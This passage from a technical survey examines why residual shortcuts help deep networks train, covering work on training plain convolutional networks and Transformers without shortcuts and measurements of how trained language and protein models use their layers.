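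Orhan and Pitkow looked for the cause of slow training in the symmetries of the network. In *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), they describe three kinds of weight settings at which some weights stop mattering individually:

- A unit drops out, for instance because its incoming weights are zero, and its outgoing weights then have no effect.
- Two units have the same incoming weights, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
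- The outputs of several units become linearly dependent, which makes one of them redundant.

At such a singularity the loss is constant along some direction, and earlier work on shallow networks showed that learning slows considerably nearby. A shortcut adds a different input to each unit, so a unit with zero incoming weights still carries a signal, and two units with equal weights still differ. Orhan and Pitkow present evidence that shortcuts improve training partly by reducing this slowdown. Shortcuts also change the size and conditioning of the gradients.

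In the product of 20 weights, the singularities are the points where a factor is zero. Writing the factors as $1 + w_i$ moves these points from $w_i = 0$ to $w_i = -1$, away from where training starts, but doesn't remove them. It is therefore too strong to say that shortcuts around a single linear layer "eliminate" singularities. The shortcuts again help by making training start farther from them.

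Li, Xu and colleagues took a more visual approach in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018). Their two-dimensional plots suggest a less rugged surface for networks with residual connections, as Zimmermann and colleagues summarise them. A plot of this kind starts from one setting of the weights $\theta^*$, picks two directions $u$ and $v$, and shows

$$F(\theta^* + a\,u + b\,v)$$

for a range of $a$ and $b$. These are measurements of real, deep networks, which none of the theorems above can offer, but a slice can mislead in several ways.

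A 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has about 850,000 weights, and the plot shows the loss along only two directions in the space of weights. Suppose the loss surface has curvature 1 in 840,000 independent directions and −1 in the other 10,000. The curvature along a random direction is then close to the average, about 0.98, so the plot looks like a bowl even though the loss curves downwards in 10,000 directions. A ridge in the plot can also mislead, because training may have gone around it in a dimension the plot leaves out.

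The scale of the weights can also make these plots misleading. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it, so larger weights make the surface look flatter without changing the function. A fair comparison has to adjust the length of $u$ and $v$ to the size of the weights. If $\theta^*$ is the end of a training run, the plot shows the surface near where training ended. The product of 20 weights, for example, has an ordinary valley around its solutions, but is hard to train because of the plateau on the way there.

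### Distance from practical networks

No theorem above compares the losses that two nonlinear plain networks of ordinary width but different depth would reach. The networks that He and colleagues trained also differ from all of these models because they use batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch during training.

With a small learning rate $\eta$, a step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. Yu and Tomasi's 44-layer plain network ended at least 0.42 above its optimal loss, with a learning rate of 0.001. If its gradient had a length of 0.03 at that point, each step would lower the loss by roughly 0.000001, and closing the gap at that pace would take more than 400,000 steps. To distinguish such a slow descent from a run that had stopped at a local minimum or a saddle, one would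 need the gradient over the whole training set, without the noise from small batches, and at least the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which has hundreds of thousands of rows.

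## Experiments that train deep networks without shortcuts

If a plain network can reach a residual network's training loss with only its starting weights or optimiser changed, the representation hypothesis is false for that network. Failure to reach that loss is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because an untried training recipe might still work.

The test is fully controlled only when the architecture stays the same, but many of the successful methods also change the activation function or the attention layers. Some of these changes don't affect the test because adjusting the weights could achieve the same thing. For example, doubling the input to an activation is equivalent to doubling the weights and bias before it. Other changes alter which functions the network can compute, so its success is weaker evidence about the original network.

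### Convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers

In 2018 Xiao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) call this result remarkable in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, because researchers had considered such networks essentially impossible to train from standard starting weights at even modestly large depths.

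The method changes only the starting weights. Each convolution's filters start at zero except at their centre, where the weights form an orthogonal matrix, up to a constant factor. Before training, each convolution therefore acts on every pixel separately and scales all directions equally before the activation is applied. The weight and bias variances give the correlation map a slope of exactly 1 for identical inputs, which is the condition $\chi = 1$ from the analysis of untrained networks.

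This condition isn't enough for every activation. The usual ReLU initialisation satisfies it, but two unrelated inputs still have a correlation of 0.99 after 50 layers. Martens and colleagues found that very deep plain ReLU networks with this initialisation did not train readily even with K-FAC, a strong second-order optimiser. The condition also allows initialisations that make the network almost linear, which slows training for a different reason.

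### Deep Kernel Shaping

Martens and colleagues wanted plain networks to train as fast as residual ones. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, controls how the whole network changes the size and similarity of signals, and it takes the depth into account. Let $Q$ be the map from the mean square of a layer's input to that of its output, and $C$ the map from the similarity of two inputs (the cosine of the angle between them) to the similarity of the outputs. The method then goes through these steps:

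1. Rescale the data so that every input vector has a mean square of 1, set the biases to zero and use the orthogonal start described above.
2. Choose how far the whole network may separate two nearly identical inputs. In one example, the slope of the network's similarity map at 1 is 1.5.
3. Divide this allowance among the layers. In a plain stack of 100 layers the slopes multiply, so each layer gets $1.5^{1/100}$, or about 1.004.
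4. Adjust the activation function until every layer satisfies
$$Q(1) = 1, \qquad Q'(1) = 1, \qquad C(0) = 0, \qquad C'(1) = 1.004.$$

The conditions on $Q$ keep the signal at its original size and keep small errors in that size from building up. With $C(0) = 0$, unrelated inputs stay unrelated. The last condition limits how quickly similar inputs separate. Even a slope slightly above 1 compounds with depth. SELU, an activation designed to keep signals at a constant size, has a slope of 1.0716, which multiplies to about 1,000 over 100 layers and to a billion over 300.

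A slope of exactly 1 would be too low. The map $C$ is convex between 0 and 1, so if it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and has slope 1 at 1, it has to be a straight line. The network would then start out linear, and its weights would have to move a long way before it could compute a nonlinear function.

To meet the four conditions, the method replaces the activation $\phi$ with

$$\hat\phi(u) = \gamma\big(\phi(\alpha u + \beta) + \delta\big).$$

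For normally distributed $u$, $\delta$ makes the average output zero and $\gamma$ makes its variance 1. A numerical solver finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the two remaining conditions. For tanh and 100 layers, this gives $\alpha = 0.090$, $\beta = -0.560$, $\delta = 0.505$ and $\gamma = 14.9$. When $u$ runs from −2 to 2, the input to tanh runs only from about −0.74 to −0.38. Tanh is almost linear there, and $\gamma$ scales the small range of outputs back to the usual size.

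The four constants don't change the set of functions the network can compute, because the weights and biases before the activation can absorb $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and those after it can absorb $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Deep Kernel Shaping is therefore equivalent to an unusual choice of starting weights for an ordinary tanh network, although gradient descent takes different steps in the rescaled version.

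With stochastic gradient descent, the method let residual networks without normalisation train on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at speeds comparable to standard ones. Removing the shortcuts as well required a strong optimiser, either K-FAC or Shampoo. With that combination, networks with neither shortcuts nor normalisation trained about as fast as standard ResNets on ImageNet. K-FAC without the method was not enough, even with earlier initialisation methods such as Xiao and colleagues'. The networks without shortcuts generalised slightly worse than standard ResNets, but this doesn't weaken the result about training.

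This comes close to the clean test for smooth activations, but it is less conclusive for the ReLU networks in which Kaiming He and colleagues found degradation. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have the same effect, which leaves three adjustable constants for four conditions. Martens and colleagues dropped the condition $Q'(1) = 1$ for ReLU. The resulting plain networks trained reasonably well with K-FAC, but more slowly than networks with any other activation the researchers tried.

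### What second-order optimisers change

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, use a simplified model that makes the effect of these optimisers easy to see. Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix, with singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$. Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta G$. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that it estimates from past gradients. If it used only the current one, the step would be

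$$-\eta\,(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\, G\, (G^\top G)^{-1/4} = -\eta\, UV^\top.$$

The idealised Shampoo step does not depend on the gradient's singular values. If they were 1 and 0.001, gradient descent would move a thousand times as far in one direction as in the other, while the Shampoo step would move equally far in both. K-FAC rescales the gradient similarly, using an estimate of the loss's curvature.

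An optimiser like K-FAC can make up for much of the poor conditioning that a long product of Jacobians causes. It still fails on its own, probably because different inputs to a badly initialised network become nearly indistinguishable by the last layer, and rescaling the gradient doesn't restore the lost differences.

### Tailored rectifiers

Zhang, Botev and Martens adapted the approach to rectifiers in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022). They used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $a$ instead of replacing them with zero. With suitably scaled weights, its correlation map is

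$$C(c) = c + \frac{(1-a)^2}{\pi(1+a^2)}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} - c\arccos c\Big).$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the map for ordinary ReLU, and $a = 1$ gives a linear layer that leaves $c$ unchanged. The slope therefore controls how fast different inputs converge. After 50 layers, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.54 at $a = 0.7$, compared with 0.99 for ordinary ReLU.

According to *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023), this work enabled plain networks to generalise nearly as well as residual ones and train nearly as fast, so removing shortcuts does not inevitably cause the overfitting seen with Deep Kernel Shaping. Matching the training speed again required a second-order optimiser. With weaker optimisers, plain convolutional networks needed more steps.

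As a test of representation, though, leaky ReLU is weaker than a pure change of starting weights. Since

$$\text{leaky}(t) = a\,t + (1-a)\,\text{ReLU}(t),$$

every unit carries a fraction of its input around the nonlinearity, which is a small shortcut of its own. An ordinary ReLU network needs two units, $\text{ReLU}(t) - a\,\text{ReLU}(-t)$, to compute the same thing. The success of these networks proves that good solutions exist for plain ReLU networks of up to twice the width, but not necessarily for those of the same width.

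### Transformers with modified attention

None of this carries over directly to Transformers, because an attention layer mixes information between positions. Without shortcuts, this mixing makes the vectors at all positions nearly the same (rank collapse). Bobby He and colleagues trained a 36-block Transformer without shortcuts on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training loss stuck at around 7.5, even with layer normalisation and with Deep Kernel Shaping in the feed-forward layers.

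"Deep Transformers without Shortcuts" uses attention matrices whose product stays well behaved. If we ignore the feed-forward layers and assume orthogonal value and output weights, the similarities between positions after $l$ layers depend on the attention matrices only through their product $A_l \cdots A_1$, where $A_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$. The product would stay well behaved if every position attended only to itself, making each $A_l$ the identity, but the attention softmax gives an exact identity only when its inputs are extreme, and then almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys.

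The alternative is to let the mixing grow slowly, with

$$A_l = L_l L_{l-1}^{-1},$$

where each $L_l$ is lower triangular. In the product, every factor except the last and the first cancels. The similarities after layer $l$ are then $L_lL_l^\top$, which the designer can choose. In the most successful version, two positions at distance $k$ have similarity $e^{-\gamma_l k}$, and $\gamma_l$ falls to 0.005 by the last layer. Neighbouring positions end up with a similarity of 0.995 and positions 100 apart with 0.61, so they remain distinguishable.

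This requires a change to the attention layer, as an example with two positions shows. To raise their similarity from 0 to 0.3 while keeping both vectors at length 1, the second position must combine 0.3 times the first vector with 0.954 times its own. These weights add up to 1.254, but softmax weights always add up to 1. Bobby He and colleagues therefore multiply each position's output by a fixed constant. They also add fixed biases to the attention scores and start the query weights at zero, so that the layer begins with exactly the matrix they chose.

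The fixed constants and biases slightly change the functions the network can compute, so this is a weaker test than changing only the starting weights. Value-SkipInit, a comparison method in the same paper, changes the network more by adding a path inside the attention layer that is effectively a shortcut around part of it.

The modified Transformers trained, but slowly. On C4, a large collection of web text, a 32-block version without shortcuts or normalisation matched the training loss of a standard Transformer after about five times as many steps with Adam. Training losses on WikiText-103 show how depth affects this:

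| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

After 100,000 steps, the results look like degradation, since the loss rises with depth from 3.12 to 3.42. After a million steps, the 72-block network has the lowest loss, and the 108-block network's loss is only 0.01 higher than the 36-block network's. The deeper networks were therefore behind early on because they trained more slowly, not because they were stuck at a higher loss. This is among the most direct evidence of slow training in networks without shortcuts, because tripling the training time in the 2015 experiments hadn't removed degradation. But these networks had a carefully designed initialization, so the results don't establish whether deeper networks would also catch up from the usual one.

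### Why attention depends on shortcuts more than other layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them like the words of a text. Each block has one shortcut around the attention layer and another around the feed-forward layers. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) removed these separately in *Always Skip Attention*. In a small 12-layer model on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent without the feed-forward shortcuts and by about 22 per cent without the attention shortcuts. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the model without attention shortcuts converged slowly, then diverged after 30 epochs. Removing the shortcuts from ConvMixer, a network with a similar layout that mixes patches by convolution, changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 per cent.

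*Always Skip Attention* traces the difference to conditioning. If $X$ holds the vectors for all patches, attention without the softmax computes

$$X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top X W_V.$$

The input $X$ appears three times, so the condition number of the output can be as large as the cube of $X$'s condition number, times a constant that depends on the weights. In a feed-forward layer without its activation, the input appears only once. If $X$ has a condition number of 10, the bound is 1,000 in the first case and 10 in the feed-forward layer, leaving out the constants.

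The shortcut changes the attention output from $XM$ to $X(M + I)$, where $M$ stands for everything to the right of the first $X$. Suppose the eigenvalues of a symmetric $M$ run from 0.001 to 10, so the largest is 10,000 times the smallest. Adding the identity raises each eigenvalue by 1, so they run from 1.001 to 11 and the largest is about 11 times the smallest.

The argument gives only an upper bound on attention's condition number, so the actual value could be lower. The proof also treats the constant from the weights as close to 1, although a random square matrix with 192 rows, the width of this model, typically has a condition number in the hundreds. A measurement on a trained vision transformer gives better support. The attention output without its shortcut was far worse conditioned than the output with it, and far worse than the feed-forward output with or without a shortcut. But that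 model was trained with shortcuts, and the measurement was of the layers' outputs, which the paper uses as a stand-in for their Jacobians.

The 22 per cent drop could in principle also be a representation problem, since attention without a shortcut computes different functions. Ruling that out required successfully training the same shortcut-free architecture.

### A vision transformer that needs only new starting weights

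In *Cutting the Skip* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ji, Martens and colleagues removed both shortcuts from the Transformer block and changed the initial weights. They left the rest of the block unchanged.

Their starting point is the Jacobian of an attention layer with respect to its input, which has two parts:

$$K = (W_V W_O)^\top \otimes A \;+\; E.$$

Here $A$ is the attention matrix, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output weights. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces every entry $p$ of the first matrix with the block $pA$. The term $E$ describes how the attention weights change with the input. A shortcut changes the relevant matrix from $K$ to $K + I$, and adding the identity raises the small singular values. Without a shortcut, $K$ itself has to be well conditioned.

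The condition number of a Kronecker product is the product of the two condition numbers, so each matrix can be treated separately. For the value and output weights, Ji, Martens and colleagues draw a random square matrix, decompose it as $USV^\top$ and set

$$W_V = c\,U, \qquad W_O = c\,V^\top.$$

The product $W_VW_O$ is then orthogonal apart from the factor $c^2$, and its condition number is exactly 1.

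The attention matrix is the harder part. With the usual random weights, all the attention scores are close to zero and softmax gives every patch nearly the same weight. The rows of $A$ are then almost identical, so its condition number is enormous. To avoid this, they choose the query and key weights so that

$$W_Q W_K^\top = \alpha Z + \beta I,$$

where $Z$ is random. The term $\beta I$ gives each patch a high score with itself, since it multiplies the patch's vector by itself. In a simulation with a 10-by-10 score matrix, scores that were all close to zero gave an attention matrix with a condition number of about 730. Adding 5 to the diagonal reduced it to about 1.1.

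If the patches attend mostly to themselves, $E$ is small too, because the attention weights hardly respond to small changes in the scores. This is why Bobby He and colleagues had rejected exact identity attention, which deprives the queries and keys of gradient. The constants are therefore a compromise. Ji, Martens and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $c = 3$ for their main model and found that the results weren't very sensitive to them. The feed-forward layers start from the scaled orthogonal weights of Deep Kernel Shaping.

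The theory assumes that the worst-conditioned layer controls the conditioning of the whole network. This holds if the layers' Jacobians overlap little and have similar sizes, but Ji, Martens and colleagues did not check these conditions.

They trained ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. AdamW is the usual optimiser for such models and rescales the step for each weight separately. SOAP is a second-order optimiser that combines Shampoo with Adam. The figures are validation accuracies in per cent:

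| Network | Starting weights | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shortcuts | Usual | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Without shortcuts | Usual | 61.4 | 77.0 |
| Without shortcuts | New | 78.1 | 80.8 |

All four results in the lower two rows come from the same architecture. With AdamW, removing the shortcuts makes the result 18.9 points worse, and the new starting weights recover 16.7 of those points. Changing only the optimiser recovers 15.6. With both changes, the network without shortcuts finishes 0.5 points ahead of the best network with shortcuts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

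The training losses show the same pattern as the validation accuracies. The shortcut-free network's training loss fell slowly and stayed high with AdamW and the usual initialisation, but converged as fast as the standard network's with SOAP and the new initialisation. A 12-layer vision transformer without shortcuts can therefore represent solutions about as good as the standard model's, and its poor result with ordinary training is a failure of optimisation.

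The network with shortcuts is only 0.2 points less accurate with SOAP than with AdamW, so second-order optimisers do not improve every network. They seem to provide something that shortcuts already provide, which fits the explanation in terms of conditioning.

### Language models with 24 layers

The method did not work well beyond twelve layers. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues extended it to language models with 24 layers and 194 million weights, trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They found that shortcut-free models became harder to train with AdamW as depth grew. Their recipe combines orthogonal starting weights with KL Shampoo, a recent variant of the Shampoo optimizer, and multiplies the attention scores in layer $l$ by $1.1^{-l}$. This factor, which falls to about 0.1 by the last layer, keeps the attention from concentrating too strongly on a few positions. Scaling the query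 weights would have the same effect, so the factor doesn't change what the network can compute.

Leaving out parts of the recipe had a drastic effect on the shortcut-free model's training loss:

| Starting weights | Optimiser | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | KL Shampoo | levels off near 7.38 |
| Orthogonal | AdamW | 6.48 after 20,000 steps |
| Orthogonal, with scaled attention scores | KL Shampoo | 2.67 |

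The architecture's optimal loss is at most about 2.67, so the runs in the first two rows had optimisation gaps of at least 4.7 and 3.8 when measured. Those runs may have been shorter than the third, but the first stopped improving within 1,000 steps at each of three learning rates. Either a better start or a better optimiser recovered most of the lost accuracy at 12 layers, but the 24-layer model needed both.

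A possible reason is that AdamW soon moves the weights away from their orthogonal initialisation. In a simplified version of Adam, each step changes every weight by plus or minus $\eta$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, this changes the output by at least $27\eta$ for some input of length 1. The idealised Shampoo step $\eta\,UV^\top$ changes the output by $\eta$ for every input of length 1. At the same learning rate, the weights therefore stay close to orthogonal for longer with Shampoo. In practice, learning rates differ between optimisers, so this comparison is only rough.

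Even with the full recipe, the model without shortcuts scored slightly lower than the models with them. Its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests was 0.435, against 0.452 for a model with shortcuts and the same optimiser, and 0.449 for one with shortcuts and AdamW. In models with 730 million weights, the gap grew from 0.017 to 0.027 (0.457 against 0.484). These larger models were wider but had the same 24 layers, so this isn't evidence about greater depth. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

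This remaining gap fits either hypothesis. A better initialisation or optimiser might close it, as happened at 12 layers. But a Transformer block without shortcuts can't in general compute everything that a block of the same width with shortcuts can, so part of the gap could come from a difference in the lowest loss each network can reach.

The recipe also slows training. The shortcut-free model with KL Shampoo took 1.70 training steps per second on four H100 processors, while the standard model with AdamW took 4.77. At those speeds, the 50,000 steps take about 8.2 and 2.9 hours respectively. The optimiser causes the slowdown, since the model with shortcuts ran at only 1.56 steps per second with KL Shampoo. Muon, a related optimiser that needs less computation, reached 4.60 steps per second without shortcuts but ended at a higher loss.

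Shortcuts remain standard because they add almost no computation and replace a slower optimiser and a delicate initialisation. This doesn't support the representation hypothesis, because a network without shortcuts that reaches the same loss can represent a solution that good, even if training it takes three times as much computation.

### Differences in what the networks learn

Shortcuts may do more than speed up the route to the same solution. Ji, Martens and colleagues also trained smaller 12-layer vision transformers without labels, using a method called DINO. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the features to say what each part of an image shows. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions in two datasets, in per cent, after 300 epochs:

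| Optimiser and features | VOC2012, with shortcuts | VOC2012, without | ADE20K, with shortcuts | ADE20K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, one layer | 56.3 | 62.3 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| AdamW, several layers | 61.6 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| SOAP, one layer | 51.3 | 57.6 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| SOAP, several layers | 61.3 | 59.5 | 25.3 | 23.7 |

The networks without shortcuts did better in five of the eight comparisons. They did worse on both datasets with SOAP and features from several layers, although an earlier checkpoint from epoch 200 scored higher than the standard network in that setting. Their advantage was larger in finding the main object in an image without further training. On VOC2012, the score rose from 32.3 with shortcuts to 53.5 without them, and a 9-layer network without shortcuts still reached 34.8.

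Ji, Martens and colleagues suggest that shortcuts keep feeding simple features from early layers into later ones, so the later layers form less abstract representations. The experiment can't confirm this because the networks with and without shortcuts also started from different weights, and the new initialisation might be responsible for some of the improvement.

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the 24-layer language models, training one with shortcuts and one without from the same starting weights, with the same optimiser, attention scaling and learning rate. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. After 50,000 steps, it averaged 115 across the layers of the model with shortcuts and 0.01 in the model without them. Extreme values make it harder to store activations in few bits. When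 they rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, the accuracy of the shortcut-free model from their main comparison stayed at 0.429, while that of the KL Shampoo model with shortcuts fell from 0.452 to 0.402.

Kurtosis describes the numbers inside a network, not the function it computes, so two models could differ this much in kurtosis and still make similar predictions. But both models were trained with identical settings, and the gap appeared early in training and widened. Shortcuts lead training to a different region of weight space, so a plain network that matches a residual network's loss has not necessarily found the same solution.

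## Measurements of how trained residual networks use their layers

Shortcuts might let a network use all its layers, or they might let it train while many of those layers do little. Researchers can investigate this by removing, swapping or replacing single layers in a trained network and measuring how the output changes.

### Deleting blocks and counting paths

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, by deleting one block at a time and leaving its shortcut in place. The error hardly changed, except when the deleted block was one of the few that downsample. In a 15-layer plain VGG network, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

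Removing many blocks at once does harm the network, though. Deleting ten at random raised the error from about 6 per cent to around 20 per cent, and deleting 20 blocks did severe damage.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. At every block a signal can go through the residual branch or along the shortcut, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them pass through exactly $k$ branches. For gradients the count is exact, because a product of factors $I + J_l$ expands into one term per path. Suppose that each branch multiplies the gradient by 0.25. A network with three blocks then has these paths:

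| Branches on the path | Paths | Gradient per path | Total | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 1% |

With 54 blocks, most paths go through about 27 branches, but each of these paths carries little gradient. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length in the trained network, sent gradients back along them, and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches. They then multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. The invented factor of 0.25 similarly puts 97 per cent of the gradient in that range.

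This also explains the results of deleting blocks. Removing ten blocks leaves only one path in a thousand overall, but about a third of the paths that pass through just five branches.

The range is approximate because the multiplication adds up the lengths of gradients that may point in different directions and partly cancel. Veit and colleagues therefore trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. The average path then passes through 11.5 branches and none through more than 23. This network had an error of 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for the full one, so a network can train well without the longest paths. But 23 blocks still contain 46 layers, and plain networks of about that depth already degrade, so the result doesn't make the ResNet equivalent to a shallow plain network.

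### Layers that refine an estimate

The path count treats a residual network as a collection of shallower networks. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) instead proposed, in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, that the blocks between two downsampling steps (a stage) all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. On this account, deleting or reordering blocks within a stage does little harm, while deleting a block that starts a new stage does more.

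If $a^k$ is a feature's value after block $k$ and $A$ the value it converges to, this account predicts that the estimates are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0.$$

Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured the difference between each block's output and the output of the last block in its stage. The average difference was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block in every stage. In the fourth stage, the early blocks gave values that were lower on average than the last block's.

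This is weaker support than it looks. If the stage's last output is used in place of $A$, the error after any block is the sum of the updates from later blocks. The spread of that error would usually shrink with depth even if the updates were unrelated. Batch normalisation also makes the average update likely to be near zero.

CIFAR-10 apparently doesn't require 110 layers, and neither reading implies that it does. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block and 1.7 million weights, as many as the 110-layer ResNet. Its test error was 6.42 per cent, compared with 6.61 for the original ResNet and 6.37 for the 2016 redesign. An 8-layer version with 23 branches per block did worse, at 7.37 per cent. *On residual network depth* (2025) cites similar results for wide, shallow ResNets, whose designers argued that adding layers to very deep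 networks helps only marginally.

### More computation or smaller steps in language models

In a Transformer, the shortcuts carry a running sum, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Deeper language models generally score better, but in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether these models use the extra layers to compute something new or spread the same computation over more layers.

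Most of their measurements are on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the contribution of every later layer changed, relative to its size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later contributions a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the prediction of the current token about as much.

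They then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the end. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction for the current token rather than compute intermediate results that other positions can use.

A problem with several steps ought to need more layers in sequence, since each step needs the result of the one before. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer $l$ by its effect $e_l$ on future tokens:

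$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

This depth score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had 20 examples, which is enough to detect a large shift but perhaps not a small one.

Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of a 48-layer one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the large model had repeated the small model's computation and then gone further, the small model's last layers would have matched the middle of the large one. The maps do leave some error, and some of that error could come from computation that only the large model does.

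Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They define effective depth more narrowly than usual, as the layer where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate this layer in three ways. One is the point where contributions stop opposing the residual stream and start to reinforce it. The other two apply the model's output layer to the stream at each depth, a technique called the logit lens. They mark where the resulting prediction comes within half its maximum distance of the final one, and where more than 30 per cent of its five top tokens agree with the final five. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, the results are:

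| Weights | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Half the distance | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

The first measure stays between 0.69 and 0.75 as a share of total depth. It changes little between easy and hard tasks, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

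Although the ratio is stable, the switch moves from layer 20 to layer 46, so the deeper model applies 26 more layers before it starts refining. Hu and colleagues interpret the stable ratio as a failure to use the available depth, but evidence like the linear maps is needed to tell whether those extra layers compute anything new. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, the half-distance measure puts the switch at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

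### Protein models

Next-word prediction might cause this pattern, since the last layers of a language model must produce a probability for every word in a large vocabulary. Protein models have only about 20 common tokens, one per amino acid, and many of them fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next token. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the layer-skipping tests to 26 protein models from seven families.

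The late layers again had weak effects on later computation in most model families, and the pattern was usually stronger in larger models. In the largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion weights, many layers in the second half could be removed with little effect on the rest. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations in 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million weights, most of the improvement in these predictions had occurred by the middle layers.

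By contrast, in ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure, mutation predictions barely improve over the first 60 per cent of the layers, and most of the gain comes later. The early layers represent sequence and structure very similarly, so Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly align the two kinds of input. Weak layers are therefore common outside language models, but they aren't always the late ones.

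### Growth of the residual stream

Most of these models use pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN), which normalises a branch's input and leaves the residual stream itself alone:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big).$$

A branch's output therefore doesn't grow automatically when the stream does. Contributions accumulate as in an untrained residual network, so $L$ independent contributions of length 1 give the stream a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the next branch then needs an output about that long to overwrite the stream's contents. Training could enlarge the outputs of late branches to compensate, but weight decay discourages that.

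The Jacobian shows the same effect. Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma_l$, so the block's Jacobian is roughly

$$I + \frac{1}{\sigma_l}J_{F_l}.$$

At a variance of 64, the second term is one eighth as large as at a variance of 1, so the block is correspondingly closer to an identity mapping.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why late layers contribute so little. They found that the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B's blocks become nearly diagonal with depth. In their theory, the variance grows at a rate between linear and exponential, and they conclude that late blocks approach the identity if the growth is exponential. Taken literally, however, their formula multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/\sigma_l$ in each layer, so the standard deviation grows by about ½ per layer and the variance grows with the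 square of the depth. Late blocks still get closer to the identity, but much more slowly than with exponential growth.

Their most useful experiment compares two 130-million-weight models that differ only in where they normalise. With Pre-LN, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference. With Post-LN, which normalises the stream after each addition, only the early layers were dispensable. The position of the normalisation thus determines where the weak layers are, but it doesn't explain why both models have them.

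### Scaling by depth

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It slows the growth of the variance and adds no weights. They report that it reaches lower training losses than earlier normalisation methods in models with 130 million to 7 billion weights.

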